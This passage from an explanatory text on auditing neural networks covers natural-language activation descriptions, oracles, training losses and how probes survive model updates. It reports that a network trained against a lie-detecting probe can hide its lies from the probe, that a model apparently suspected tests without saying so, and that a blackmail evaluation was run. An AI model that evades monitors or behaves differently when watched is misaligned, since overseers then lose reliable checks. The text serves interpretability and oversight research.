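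Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret activations without questions chosen in advance. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, and the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variance. The description is a bottleneck of under 500 tokens, and like a sparse autoencoder, it can omit a property that hardly changes the activation.

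The descriptions contain many false details, and further training didn't reduce them. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme and claims that recurred at several tokens were right more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any suspicion by other methods. They argue that an unprompted description is better evidence than an oracle's answer, because a question like "Does the model think the user is Russian?" suggests an answer.

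Their strongest evidence is the audit in which sparse autoencoders didn't help. Automated auditors that used the descriptions could identify the model's hidden motive without access to its training data. The researchers had built the tool from the model they were auditing, so a tool built this way doesn't have to fail as the Taboo oracles did.

An auditor can treat a description that mentions Q as a reason to run a probe or a removal test, but the lack of a mention is only very weak evidence that Q is absent.

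### Read earlier or more widely

When a reading fails, the easiest remedy is usually to read more of the network, since this leaves the network unchanged. Moving from layer 18 to layer 22 of the target model improved Bauer and colleagues' oracle slightly, by 0.025 on their benchmark. Reading five neighbouring layers together brought a gain of 0.05 but slowed training. Reading more tokens can help more. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 at explaining why a model was about to backtrack when it read only the last token's activations, and 2.10 when it read those of the last 50 tokens.

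Reading a deeper layer isn't always better. In the audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, descriptions of a layer just before the middle of the network revealed that the model had information about its scorer's biases. Descriptions of a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but didn't reveal that the model had this information.

If the reading point is a true bottleneck, finding the information at an earlier point shows that the network once had it, but doesn't show that later steps can still use it.

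### Train the state to carry Q

A developer can also add a loss that rewards the state for keeping Q, or for keeping something that requires Q.

For sequence models, one option is multi-token prediction, which trains the network to predict several future tokens from the same state. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained small transformers to find routes through random graphs and street networks. They took pairs of states with different next steps but the same token two steps ahead, and measured how much more similar these states were than random pairs. On random graphs, training on two tokens instead of one raised this excess similarity from 0.027 to 0.210. The training has to predict about as far ahead as the property of interest matters. For pairs with the same token four steps ahead, the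 excess similarity was only 0.062 with two-token training, compared with 0.171 with four-token training.

The method can also teach the network transitions that don't exist. In a simpler model, the training routes were A to C to E and B to D to E. Because C and D both lead to E, two-token training strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurs in the data. Zhong and colleagues call such errors structural hallucinations and reduce them with extra loss terms that tie each predicted state to the state the network later reaches. If training makes states with a shared future more alike, facts about the past that no longer matter may also become harder to read in an audit.

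For agents, a common addition is an inverse dynamics loss, which trains the network to infer the agent's action from the states before and after it. *AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang et al., 2026) added this loss to LeWorldModel, then trained the network further so that slightly noisy images lead to the same predictions as clean ones. Success on noisy images rose from 15.3% to 81.5% on the block-pushing task Push-T, and from 65.7% to 88.7% on a navigation task.

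Some of this gain may come simply from training on noisy images. The researchers measured how consistently each model ranked the effects of different actions across clean and noisy images, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On Push-T, the action loss alone raised this score from 0.81 to 0.97, and the noise training raised it further, to nearly 1. In the navigation task, the action loss made almost no difference, and the improvement from 0.90 to 0.98 came with the noise training.

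Inverse dynamics ensures only that a representation keeps what the agent controls, as the earlier example of a car at a traffic light suggests. Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MotionJEPA*, using a version of Pong in which the agent moves two bats, a ball flies between them and a scoreboard changes slowly. They trained flexible probes to recover the bats, ball and scoreboard from the representation. The table shows the probes' errors, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

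| Encoder | Ball | Bats | Scoreboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with random weights | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWorldModel, standard settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned for this game | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Inverse dynamics, standard settings | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| Inverse dynamics, tuned for this game | 0.983 | 0.002 | 1.003 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

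The untrained encoder kept some information about all three items, while LeWorldModel and inverse dynamics each lost two of them with standard settings. Tuning recovered most of what LeWorldModel had lost, but didn't help inverse dynamics record the ball or the score. LeWorldModel's improvement gives developers a reason to try better settings before adding a new loss. Karmann and colleagues' own method, MotionJEPA, trains the state to encode whatever changes between two frames, whether or not the agent caused it. The researchers also designed the games, so the size of MotionJEPA's advantage may not carry over to other tasks.

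### Why training on Q can spoil the check

After a developer trains a network to carry Q, a successful probe mainly shows that the training worked, and is no longer evidence that the original task required Q. The network may compute Q in one part of its state only because of the added loss, while its output depends on something else. It may also learn the mistakes in the labels, as the reader in the diamond example did.

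The problem is worse if the developer rewards the network for passing the check. Suppose a probe detects lies, and training penalises the network whenever the probe flags a reply. The penalty falls whether the network lies less or encodes its lies in a form the probe can't read. Similarly, attempts to censor race in a gender classifier reduced the first reader's accuracy, but a converter made much of the information about race readable again.

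A developer who wants both the added loss and an independent check should keep a set of labels out of training, collected in a different way from the training labels. The auditor can then test the network on those labels with a new kind of reader, and check whether the network's behaviour also changed. The developer can keep the original network intact by training only a copy, but a reading of the copy doesn't describe the original.

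### Use the input or the behaviour instead

Often the auditor doesn't need the state. A moderation team that wants to find writers at risk can train a separate model on the posts, which contain at least as much information as any state computed from them. This takes labels and computing power, and it doesn't show what the audited network has recorded or uses.

A reader built on a large model may be answering from its own knowledge rather than from the activations. Jakkli and colleagues asked such readers, called oracles, what a Chinese model was withholding on politically sensitive subjects. An ordinary copy of the model, given only the text of the conversation, did about as well on most prompts and sometimes better. The oracle also revealed censored facts more readily without activations than with them, so its answers came at least partly from its own knowledge.

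An auditor worried about what a network does can test its behaviour. In an informal check, Karvonen and colleagues found three errors among fourteen details a model gave about a film. An oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, two of them correctly, but asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well.

Behaviour tests cover only the situations someone thought to try, and models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of such recognition in 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6. In 10 of them, more than 5% of transcripts had at least one activation whose description suggested that the model suspected a test. In 7 of those 10, the model never said it suspected one. Nobody can check these suspicions directly, but they became less common when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. The measure can also undercount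 suspicion. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it detected less suspicion than the model expressed openly, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

### How long a verdict lasts

Developers often change a model after an audit. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tests how such changes affect linear probes. Duan trained probes on two language models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests the model should refuse, then updated the models and tested the same probes without retraining them. Each combination of model, probe task, update, layer and training sample counts as one case, for a total of 2,520.

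Some updates were quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Others were fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, added weights kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, added weights merged into the model | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
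| LoRA on a quantized model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Across all updates, the AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that detect requests the model should refuse. The drop in AUROC can understate the damage to a probe that must rarely raise false alarms. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Duan found that the share of harmful requests detected fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

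The information usually survived the update. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they typically regained 98% of the lost performance. He also repaired old probes without new labels. To do this, he ran the same prompts through both versions of a model and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, although he counted a probe as repaired if it regained just half its loss or reached an AUROC of 0.70. A probe's failure after an update is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost the information.

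The main comparison covers only two fairly small models and four fine-tuning runs per model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the difference between quantization and fine-tuning is large enough to act on. An auditor should repeat the readings after any fine-tuning and at least spot-check them after quantization. Clearances should be rechecked in the same way, because fine-tuning could also make a property readable that earlier probes missed.

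A model's behaviour can change even when a reading of its internal state doesn't. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) compared the internal states of 14 models, some of which had lost their safety training. In several, harmful and harmless requests no longer produced clearly different states. One modified model still separated them as clearly as a normal model, yet it complied with nearly every harmful request. Apparently its state still recorded that a request was harmful, but its answers no longer depended on that information. This is a single case in a small study, but a short test of the model's answers revealed a change that no probe for harmful requests would have caught.
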